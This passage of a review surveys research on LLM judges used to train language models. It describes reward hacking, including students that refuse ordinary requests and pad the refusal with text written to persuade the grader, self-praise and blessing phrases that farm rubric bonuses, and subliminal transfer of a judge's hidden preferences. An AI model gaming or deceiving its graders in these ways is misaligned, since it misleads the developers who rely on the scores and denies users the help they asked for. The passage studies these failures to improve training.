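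The size of the training set made more difference. With 128 problems or fewer, He and colleagues saw no collapse within 600 steps, whereas sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. They suggest that a student can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. This would help explain the success of Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping at the peak, which a developer can find with a small labelled set. (Outside checks on some of the votes can also keep training stable.)

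The fixed key probably kept Yue and Vance's students from learning to answer 0 to everything. When the vote changes with the student, that strategy is rewarded because it creates a unanimous majority. With a key made before training, it would earn almost no reward. Their runs were also short, used only 750 questions and penalised drift, so they do not test whether a fixed vote would still work over 1,000 steps on a large dataset. A fixed vote also prevents the labels from improving along with the student. In one experiment by Zuo and colleagues, where the labels did improve, the student's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority votes.

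## A judge's unrelated preference that reaches the student

Yue and Vance's strict judges taught students to avoid a whole category of questions, but a developer with an answer key could have found the false rejections that caused this. An answer key cannot reveal every bias. If a student is asked to write a list of arbitrary numbers, no list is more correct than another, so no verdict can be wrong and J has no meaning, but a judge may still favour some lists because of an unrelated preference. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether scores shaped by such a preference can change what the student says about something else.

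The idea comes from subliminal learning, which researchers first reported in 2025. For example, a model that is fond of owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model that trains on them becomes fonder of owls. According to Anthropic's account, this doesn't happen when the two models have different base models. In subliminal learning, as in preference leakage between related models, the second model copies the first one's text. But Kim and Choi's students trained only on their own lists and the judge's scores, and never saw any text their judges wrote.

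### Two judges for every comparison

The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of either invented words or decimal numbers such as 3.47. A program checked the format, and a list that broke the rules or contained either animal's name got the lowest reward in its group.

The judge was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal. In half of the settings the preference came from a prompt that began "You love elephants", and in the other half from fine-tuning on 400 examples. The judge scored each of the student's lists by the log-probability it assigned to that list, so a list scored well if the judge would have been likely to write it. Training ran for 80 steps of GRPO with groups of eight lists.

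A student's feelings about animals can drift during such training for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal, such as learning the list format. Kim and Choi therefore paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a second animal. Let *B* be the student's average log-probability of naming the first animal minus that of naming the second, over 40 test items such as questions about its favourite animal. Transfer is half the difference between the changes in *B* in the two runs:

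$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta B_{\text{first}} - \Delta B_{\text{second}})$$

In one setting, with shrews and cuttlefish, *B* rose by 0.216 on average under the shrew judge, equivalent to a 24% increase in the relative likelihood of "shrew". But *B* also rose by 0.159 under the cuttlefish judge, so most of the increase did not depend on which animal the judge preferred. *S* was only 0.029, so the relative likelihood of "shrew" ended about 6% higher under the shrew judge than under the cuttlefish judge.

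### A small shift, and mostly unchanged answers

The experiment had 48 settings, which combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. In two settings, the student wrote too many badly formed lists. Kim and Choi found that the preference transferred in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be false. All 17 were in the direction of the judge's animal, and an eighteenth narrowly missed the threshold. Under a looser test, the student moved towards the judge's animal in 22 settings and away from it in 2, while chance alone would produce about 2 of each. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident, although the result in any one setting might be.

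The average *S* in the 18 settings was 0.035, which corresponds to a difference of about 7% in the relative likelihood of the two names. If a student began with the names equally likely, this would raise the first name's share from 50% to about 52%. The differences ranged from about 2% to 18%. These may be underestimates because rounding in the students' weights hides some of the change. *S* was 1.3 to 5 times larger in eight settings measured at higher precision.

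The students' actual answers mostly stayed the same. The researchers sampled answers in twelve settings, and in two of them the students' choice of animal moved towards the judge's, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points on the same halved measure. Neither shift is statistically significant after correction for the twelve tests, and one came from a setting where transfer had not been established. A user talking to these students would almost certainly not notice a difference.

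### What in the scores carries the preference

When judging numbers, each animal's prompt made the judge favour slightly larger or smaller values, unrelated to the animal's real size. When judging invented words, judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. The preference was less well hidden in one setting, because the Qwen student sometimes wrote words like "squishy" and "goo", which the slug judge favoured. The other findings hold without that setting.

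The judge's fondness for an animal may matter less than the mention of it. When Kim and Choi changed "You love" to "You hate" in the judge's prompt in six settings, the judge's scores kept much of their pattern. Transfer appeared in five of the six settings with "love", three with "hate" and two with the neutral "You have read about". Where "hate" had an effect, the student moved towards the animal its judge was told it hated. So it's a little misleading to say that the judge passed on its preference, because the prompt changed the judge's scores incidentally and those scores happened to move the student's preference.

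To confirm that the scores caused the transfer, the researchers had both judges score every list in two settings. They then trained students on the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. Neither final value was distinguishable from zero, although the students had changed about as much overall as before.

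This rules out a flaw in the pairing that creates differences by itself, but the test is limited because two runs with the same reward can differ only by chance. It would be more informative if doubling the difference between the judges also doubled the transfer, but *S* rose to 0.118 in one setting and fell to 0.045 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

The difference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in scores. It could still matter because a slight preference can change which of two similar lists in a group ranks higher. When Kim and Choi replaced the scores with a fixed value for each rank, transfer was about the same.

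### Four stages at which transfer can fail

For the first training step, a simple approximation shows what transfer requires:

$$S \approx \eta \sum_i d_i k_i$$

Here *η* is the learning rate and *d*<sub>i</sub> is half the difference between the advantages that the two judges would give list *i*. The last term, *k*<sub>i</sub>, measures how much making that list more likely also moves the student towards the first animal. Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages:

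- **Emission.** The judge's animal has to affect its scores for the lists. It did in 45 of the 46 settings, so this was rarely the obstacle.
- **Absorption.** The lists that gain from the judge's bias have to be ones that move the student towards the same animal. Suppose an elephant judge favours larger numbers. If learning to write larger numbers happens to make the student likelier to say "tiger", the bias pushes the wrong way.
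- **Transfer.** The small pushes have to add up over 80 steps. The student's lists change during training, and a bias that helped the judge's animal at first may later work against it.
- **Behaviour.** The shift has to reach the form of the name that the student would actually use. In one setting with warblers and slugs it reached the capitalised singular, as in "Warbler", and the sampled answers moved slightly. A setting with sloths and lemurs had twice the transfer, but not in that form, and the answers didn't move.

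The stages help describe a failure, but they are poor predictors. Absorption before training correlated with transfer at about 0.49 across 35 settings, yet the setting with the strongest absorption had an *S* of just 0.007. A rule that used absorption to predict which settings would show transfer was right 57% of the time, while always predicting "no transfer" would have been right 61%.

### Judges from other models

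Kim and Choi then swapped the judges, so that Qwen scored the Llama student's lists and Llama scored the Qwen student's. The judge's preferred animal still affected its scores in 45 of 46 settings, but transfer was not established in any setting. It failed at the absorption stage because each judge's bias favoured lists that would have moved its own model towards the animal, and these were mostly not the lists that would move the student.

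These tests used only eight pairs of runs per setting, while every setting with established transfer had at least 16, so finding no established transfer here exaggerates the contrast. The average over all settings is a fairer comparison. It was 0.016 when the judge was the student's own model and 0.002 (interval −0.001 to 0.005) when the judge came from the other family. The effect with the other family's judge could therefore be zero, or up to about a third of the effect with the student's own model.

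Sharing a model family was also not enough for the judge's preference to reach the student. Judges with 8 billion parameters, one from each family, produced no established transfer in any of 16 combinations, even when judge and student were both Llama or both Qwen.

A judge from another model family may still pass an unrelated preference to the student. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, scored pairs of answers in ordinary preference datasets by how well they fitted a hidden instruction, then trained students on the highest-scoring pairs. A student could learn to reply in Spanish from data with no Spanish in it, and the effects carried over to other model families. Each pair correlates only slightly with the target behaviour, but these correlations add up over thousands of pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*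 (2026) likewise reports that pairs selected this way passed sycophancy or misalignment to different students.

The results may differ because Aden-Ali and colleagues could search a large, varied collection for the pairs that best served the hidden purpose. Kim and Choi's judges could rank only eight meaningless lists at a time, and most of each score reflected something else.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

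A fondness for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges whose prompts stated a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired with judges whose prompts stated a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. The students again wrote only invented words or numbers. The test questions were about the students' own manner, such as "What is your style when you reply?" Each setting had 40 pairs of runs. The table shows which way the student had moved, relative to its judge's disposition, by the end of training.

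| Judge's disposition | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | Away |
| Harsh | No clear effect | No clear effect | Towards | Towards |
| Persuasive | No clear effect | Towards | Towards | Away |

The harsh judge's effect on the Qwen student that wrote invented words was the most consistent. The rude judge also moved that student towards rudeness partway through training, but the results no longer established this transfer at the end. In the two settings marked "away", the student ended up further from its judge's disposition than the opposite judge's student did.

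The researchers call this a safety risk, and it is more worrying than the result about animals. But the tests measured how likely the students were to describe themselves as harsh or rude, not whether they treated anyone more rudely. The choices implied by those likelihoods moved by at most one percentage point.

Kim and Choi suggest checking a judge before training by giving it opposite dispositions and measuring the first two stages on the student's own text. In this experiment, the three settings with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, and the others initially moved in the predicted direction. But the check would not have predicted the later reversals, and it can find only dispositions that someone thinks to test.

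### An earlier result with preference labels

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had already shown that a judge's choices between a student's own answers might carry a preference. Student and judge were both Qwen2.5-7B. The student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and the judge scored each sequence *c* twice, with and without a prompt about loving a certain animal:

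$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{animal prompt}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

Each pair consisted of the sequences with the highest and lowest *Δs*, and the student trained on these pairs with DPO. A second student trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control student trained on pairs that a neutral judge chose.

With a cat-loving judge, the student gave "cat" a higher probability than the control did on 80% of test questions, compared with 2% for the student with reversed labels. A figure of 50% would mean no difference from the control. For lions, the figures were 96% and 4%. The result for pandas was much weaker, at 44% and 28%.

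These effects look larger than Kim and Choi's, probably in part because the studies are designed differently. Magistrali and colleagues subtract the neutral score, which removes almost everything except the animal's influence. Kim and Choi stress that 96% to 99.6% of their judges' effect is common to all the judges, and that a judge's full score in ordinary training includes this common part. Magistrali and colleagues also collected all their labels before training, whereas Kim and Choi's judges scored new lists at every step. The models and measures differ too, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

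Magistrali and colleagues also tested a more ordinary judge, which read two sequences and chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". When the judge's preference for an animal came only from a prompt, the effect was reversed. The student trained on normal labels favoured the animal more than the student trained on reversed labels on only 0% to 34% of questions. When the judge had the prompt and had already learned the preference through training, the figure was 2% for cats, 84% for lions and 62% for pandas.

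### Larger models and ordinary judges

Both experiments show that a judge's scores can carry information unrelated to the quality of the text, and that a student can absorb some of it. However, the conditions favoured this transfer, because the judge was usually the same model as the student, its preference was deliberately strong, and its score was a precise log-probability. Most judges in practice write a grade or choose an answer, which conveys much less, and the one attempt with such a judge gave inconsistent results. The findings apply most directly to training methods that use a model's log-probabilities as rewards. When a model grades its own answers against a rubric, as DeepSeek's does, the judge and student are the same model, but nobody has tested whether rubric scores carry preferences in this way.

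The largest student in either experiment had 7 billion parameters, and training was short. Longer training might strengthen the effect or erase it. When Kim and Choi extended one setting to 160 steps, *S* peaked at 0.100 around step 48 and then fell to 0.018. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning from text depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Learning from scores may be less fragile, but it isn't safe to assume that the effect will survive a change of method.

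*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) offers some evidence about an ordinary judge, in which nobody had planted a preference. GPT-4o labelled the preference data for Tulu 3, a model with public training data, and those data name almost no brands. When GPT-4o and the model's earliest version favoured different brands, training on the preference data moved the model's choices towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. This is a larger change in behaviour than any in Kim and Choi's sampled answers.

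But the preference could reach the student without a hidden signal. GPT-4o may prefer answers that reflect a certain general taste, and a student that learns this taste may reasonably apply it to brands. The researchers also had to ask a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data. Tulu 3 had only one judge, so no paired run shows how far its choices would have moved under another judge's labels.

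## Judges trained on a stronger model's scores

GPT-4o's preferences went directly into Tulu 3's training. A developer can instead use a strong model's scores to train a smaller, cheaper judge that grades the student. The usual test of such a judge is how closely its scores match the strong model's on new answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also trained students with the judges and found that agreement with the strong model poorly predicted what the students would learn.

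### How closely the judges matched the labels

The strong model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers to a wide mix of requests from 0 to 9, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score and nothing else. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b had written before each score. A round of GRPO followed, in which a valid score earned the reward

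$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where *s* is the score from gpt-oss-120b and *ŝ* is the judge's. This second stage mainly fixed malformed outputs, which fell from 5–10% of the total to under 1%.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, *D*<sub>o</sub> is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same answer, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average squared difference expected if the scores were paired at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, *D*<sub>e</sub> is about 18. An alpha of 0.88 then means that *D*<sub>o</sub> is about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 1.5 points.

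On 738 examples, training raised the 14B non-reasoning judge's alpha from 0.42 to 0.88. The reasoning judges reached 0.86 with 4 billion parameters and 0.89 with 8 billion. These figures alone would give little reason to choose a reasoning judge, since the 8B one generated almost a thousand reasoning tokens per answer.

### What the students learned

Liu and colleagues trained three students (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b then scored each student's answers to 1,000 separate requests.

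Most students trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. Larger judges led to a higher peak and a later fall, but neither they nor a penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the fall. For students trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising along with those from their own judge.

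The researchers then varied how they trained the judges:

| Judge | Alpha | Students' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 0.80 | Worse than with medium reasoning |
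| 8B, imitated medium reasoning | 0.86 | Better, but below long reasoning |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Students hacked the judge with the highest alpha. The 4B judge that imitated long reasoning and the 8B judge that learned from rewards alone had almost identical alphas (0.859 and 0.860), but their students' scores moved in opposite directions.

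The way alpha was calculated helps explain why it did not reveal this. It was measured on answers from other models, which were unlikely to contain the tricks a student would later discover. It also combined answers to all the requests, so a judge could do well by telling very good answers from very bad ones. GRPO compares only one student's answers to the same request, and these may differ in quality by less than the judge's typical error.

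### High scores for deceptive answers

When the researchers read the outputs of the students trained with reasoning judges, they found that the high scores came from deception. The students refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusal with text meant to persuade the grader that refusing was correct. This happened in all 100 outputs the researchers inspected from the Llama student of the 4B reasoning judge, the case they describe in most detail.

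The instructions for gpt-oss-120b already included a check for answers written to manipulate the score, because earlier trials had produced some. Liu and colleagues added rules specifically against this strategy, but it still worked.

It also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a popular benchmark in which an LLM, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On its 250 creative writing requests, the Llama student scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On 500 harder, mostly technical requests, where the baseline was stronger, it scored 39.1%. The students that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

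A second Llama student, trained by a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard requests, again by producing deceptive outputs. For the hard requests, GPT-4.1 was instructed to write its own answer before judging. That precaution worked well in Zhou's arithmetic experiment, where the judge only had to compare two numbers, but it gave little protection here.

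A model that checks a student can therefore be hacked even if the student never trains on its scores. The Llama student received no rewards from gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, but both models shared a weakness that the student had found in a 4-billion-parameter judge.

Liu and colleagues attribute the reasoning judges' effect on the scores to their access to the labelling model's reasoning, and suggest that such detailed supervision may be important. A less favourable explanation also fits the results. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may inherit its flaws, so outputs that fool the judge tend to fool gpt-oss-120b too. A non-reasoning judge has different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b could detect the outputs that exploited them. On this reading, the students exploited both kinds of judge, but gpt-oss-120b detected this only when it did not share the judge's flaw. The experiment can't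 separate the two explanations because no human scored the students over the course of training. It is also unclear whether the reasoning judges' students were any better at their task before they learned to deceive the judges.

The scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster, like the sudden jump in the earlier case of a student trained by GPT-4o. A jump like this is a warning sign and a good reason to read the outputs. In this experiment, reading even a few would have been enough to notice the problem.

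### Accuracy when people supply the labels

When humans label the test answers, a judge's measured accuracy does give some indication of its value. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison mentioned earlier, in which judges at or below 81% accuracy harmed a student and judges at or above 92% helped it. The test set has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong answer. At least two people labelled every answer. The judges saw the reference answer and only had to decide whether the student's answer matched it.

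Yan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on a large set of mathematics problems, using a different judge each time. Because half of the test answers are right, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The last column gives Gupta and Joshi's summary of the direction of the effect.

| Judge | Accuracy | J | Accuracy on disputed answers | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% | Worse than before training |
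| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | 51.5% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | 72.4% | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | 84.3% | Better |

The Qwen3-1.7B result is the most informative. If the judge's errors were random, a J of 0.62 would have slowed the student's learning without making it worse, since Rad and colleagues' students improved even at a J of 0.3. Either the student learned to trigger some of the judge's errors, or the judge was much less accurate on the student's answers than on the test set. Yan and colleagues attribute the harm to biased rewards but did not test for reward hacking.

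The comparison can't establish 81% and 92% as thresholds, because it covers only four judges and one student, and no judge's accuracy falls between those figures. The figures also depend on the test. The fourth column shows accuracy on 1,000 answers about which five strong models had disagreed. About 71% of those answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored almost as high as Qwen3-4B, which still taught the student well. The comparison also doesn't cover training with judges that lack a reference. When the researchers removed the reference, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 74.4%, but they did not use it to train a student in that condition.

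Overall accuracy can also mislead when it averages over different kinds of answers. The rule-based checker Math-Verify was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 81.1% for Qwen3-1.7B, but it was slightly more accurate on numerical answers (85.6% against 83.2%). Most of its shortfall came from multiple-choice and text answers, which a developer training on numerical problems would not need it to grade. Averages can also hide damage to the student. Yue and Vance found that a strict judge made the student fail at one category of questions while its overall results looked normal.

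Once a judge is adequate, making it more accurate may improve the student only slightly. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained judge that graded far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved a student by only 0.8 points more. Training a judge for accuracy can even backfire. Huang and colleagues found that their more accurate judge began accepting responses with no content.

### A less accurate judge that taught better

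A judge that is worse at predicting which answer people prefer can also be more useful. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a judge that checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no questions written for the request, such as whether a translation is in Spanish and whether it is complete. Qwen2.5-72B writes the list and scores the answer on each item 25 times. The procedure averages these scores and, where a program can check an item exactly, includes the program's result in the average.

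The researchers compared the checklist judge with two specialised reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers. The checklist judge was right on 88.5% of the reasoning pairs, compared with 98.1% for Skywork and 97.3% for ArmoRM. It also scored well below both on safety. On difficult chat questions it scored 80.7%, between ArmoRM's 76.8% and Skywork's 89.9%.

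They then had each judge choose between pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B and trained that model on the choices with DPO. Only the checklist judge improved the student on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the student met every constraint in 71.4% of requests before this training and 75.3% after training with the checklist judge. The share fell to 69.5% with Skywork and 70.4% with ArmoRM. It also fell, to 70.3%, when Qwen2.5-72B judged without a checklist, so the benefit did not come from using a large judge.

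Skywork raised the student's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, from 33.5% to 44.8%, while the checklist judge raised it only to 36.2%. The checklist judge was better at teaching the student to follow detailed instructions, which RewardBench hardly measures. A judge's accuracy on a test is mainly useful when the test resembles the skill the developer wants to teach.

Liu and colleagues' results are also a reason to be careful with these gains, because LLMs do much of the grading on several of the benchmarks. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the average rose by only 1.3 points, and the researchers note that small differences there are probably noise. In early trials, students hacked the checklist judge too, by writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers stopped this by adding to every checklist a requirement to address the request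 directly.

One of their examples suggests why the checklist helped. Without it, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and an incoherent string that mixed several languages. With it, the judge gave them 95.2 and 0. Skywork distinguished the two, but it also gave quite different scores (33.1 and 8.0) to two good sentences containing the word "dense". So a judge can give poor training feedback by missing a real difference or by scoring a difference that doesn't matter.

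### Tied scores

Missed differences do particular harm in GRPO, because the student learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, even if one is much better than the others.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured how often this happens. Their tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have the same score, and their uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every score is the same. In one of their examples, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 are tied, for a tie rate of 53.6%. The group is not uniform, so it still provides a training signal. The advantages are about +0.47 for each of the six tied answers, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The student learns to avoid the worst answer, but learns nothing about which of the six is best.

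The researchers trained small Qwen student models on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a judge checked the answer against several criteria, and the reward combined the results. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it rated each from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and fewer uniform groups in seven of them.

Students trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, close to an even split. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, they scored higher in seven of eight. Yet ratings made that judge less accurate in all four settings where the researchers compared it with the majority verdict of three stronger models. The finer scores apparently helped the students more than the lost accuracy hurt them.

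Most of the gains were small. On HealthBench, a medical test, one student scored 0.269 with ratings and 0.261 without. The largest gain with gpt-oss-20b was from 0.557 to 0.589, on a test of research questions. All these scores came from gpt-oss-120b, which belongs to the same family as the training judge and is the model that Liu and colleagues' students deceived. The study is reasonable evidence that ratings reduce ties, but weaker evidence that the students gave better answers.

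Checking all the criteria in one call instead of separately had the opposite effect. It saved computation but produced more uniform groups in all eight settings and lowered the judge's accuracy in seven. The students did better in only six of the 16 comparisons. Accuracy and ties got worse together, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

Accuracy alone does not make a judge useful for training. Accuracy on pairs measures how often the better answer gets the higher score, but not how much higher. If one judge scores good and bad answers 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, both are 100% accurate, but the second gives a much weaker training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when the scores of a student's answers vary too little, so a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher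 than a less accurate one. The variation also depends on the student. A judge that separates terrible answers from passable ones may be useful to a weak student but give nearly every answer from a stronger student the same score, so the best judge for one student may not be the best for another.

GRPO partly avoids this problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. But it can't separate answers whose scores are exactly tied. Liu and colleagues reduced ties by using the judge's expected score, which weights each possible score by the probability the judge assigns to it. If a judge assigns 50% probability to a 7 and 50% to an 8, the answer gets 7.5.

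However, fewer ties are not always better, because two equally good answers should tie. A finer score might separate them based on a slight bias toward headings or length, and the student would learn that bias. Measuring ties is therefore most useful when combined with a check of what the judge's small score differences depend on.

### From checkable to open-ended answers

Labels from a stronger model carry that model's flaws, and human labels are expensive. Questions with known answers are a third source of labels. A program can pair a right answer with a wrong one and reward the judge for picking the right one, so the judge is trained against ground truth even if it later grades answers that can't be checked. *OpenReward* (2025) describes two systems trained with rewards of this kind, JudgeLRM and J1. J1 also turns open-ended requests into judging tasks with a known correct verdict.

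The hope is that a judge trained this way learns to check carefully in general. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers got better results with reasoning judges on fixed tests, but did not systematically examine what happens when these judges train students.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how well the skill carries over to new material in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on pairs of right and wrong answers to questions from competition mathematics and a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The answers came from weaker models, which got 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems right, and stronger, mostly newer models, which got 42% to 50% right.

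Judges trained on the weaker models' mathematics answers were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the stronger models' answers, in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training. A student that improves during training creates much the same problem as a newer model, so its judge may need fresh labelled answers as the student improves.

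These losses are fairly modest, but every question still had a known answer. The study did not test a move to essays or advice, which is a much larger change. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that skill at checking answers may come at the expense of broader judgment, though not always. In their tests without references, two specialised reward models picked the right answer in 76% and 78% of pairs, compared with 62% to 70% for four general ones. On RewardBench, which covers chat and safety as well as reasoning, the specialised models scored 76% and 82% and the general ones 89% to 93%. But the better of the two specialised models also had the highest score on RM-Bench, another general test.

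## Rubric scoring in medicine and science

Many questions in medicine and science have no single right answer. A rubric breaks such a question into written criteria that a judge can mark one at a time. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but it can still be wrong if the judge misapplies the criteria or the criteria leave out something that matters.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting all of it quickly is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq. Each of the rubric's seven criteria has a label that sets its weight. The last column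 shows the marks for a hypothetical answer that correctly calculates 780 mEq but recommends giving all of it in the first four hours.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose for safety | Important | 0.7 | No |
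| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the deficit is severe | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise. The answer in the table earns 2.0 of 5.3, or 0.38. A careless judge might see the calculation, overlook the missing safety adjustment, and credit the fourth criterion too, which would raise the reward to 0.51. Even with a careful judge, an answer that met all seven criteria would get the full reward if it recommended a harmful second drug, because no criterion mentions other drugs.

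Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, but it makes it harder to see how the judge arrived at a grade.

### Biases built in on purpose

When nobody knows how good an open-ended answer really is, it is hard to tell whether rising scores mean better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding biases of known size. They model a judge's score *s* as

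$$s = q + B + \varepsilon$$

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases and *ε* is random noise. A student hacks the judge when training raises the average *B* but not the average *q*. With an ordinary judge, only the total is visible. The researchers therefore used two judges. One scored the answer against the rubric, and the other checked for a chosen feature, which earned a bonus of 0.5. The rubric score stands in for true quality, although the judge that gives it (Qwen3.5-27B) will have some biases of its own. The bonus is large, considering that the researchers counted a rubric score above 0.5 as a success.

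The researchers tested four features: certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. They tested each on two datasets, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench (medical conversations with criteria written by physicians), which made eight settings. The student, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus in six of them. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the step when the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

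| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

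The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature tended to accompany success. In both datasets, students exploited features with a higher odds ratio sooner, probably because training on real quality also made those features more common. Six runs are not many, but a perfect ordering in both datasets would happen by chance only one time in 36. No student exploited blessings on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student rarely produced these features on those tasks, so it might still have found them with longer training.

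Students took longest to discover self-praise, but exploiting it was no less harmful. It left them well below their starting scores on both HealthBench and IFBench, the test for the VerInstruct students. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3.

This damage is harder to explain than the plateaus in the arithmetic experiment, where the word "Certainly" alone earned full marks. Here, once every answer in a group has the feature, the bonus cancels out and only quality should matter. But the rubric scores still stalled or fell in the six hacked runs.

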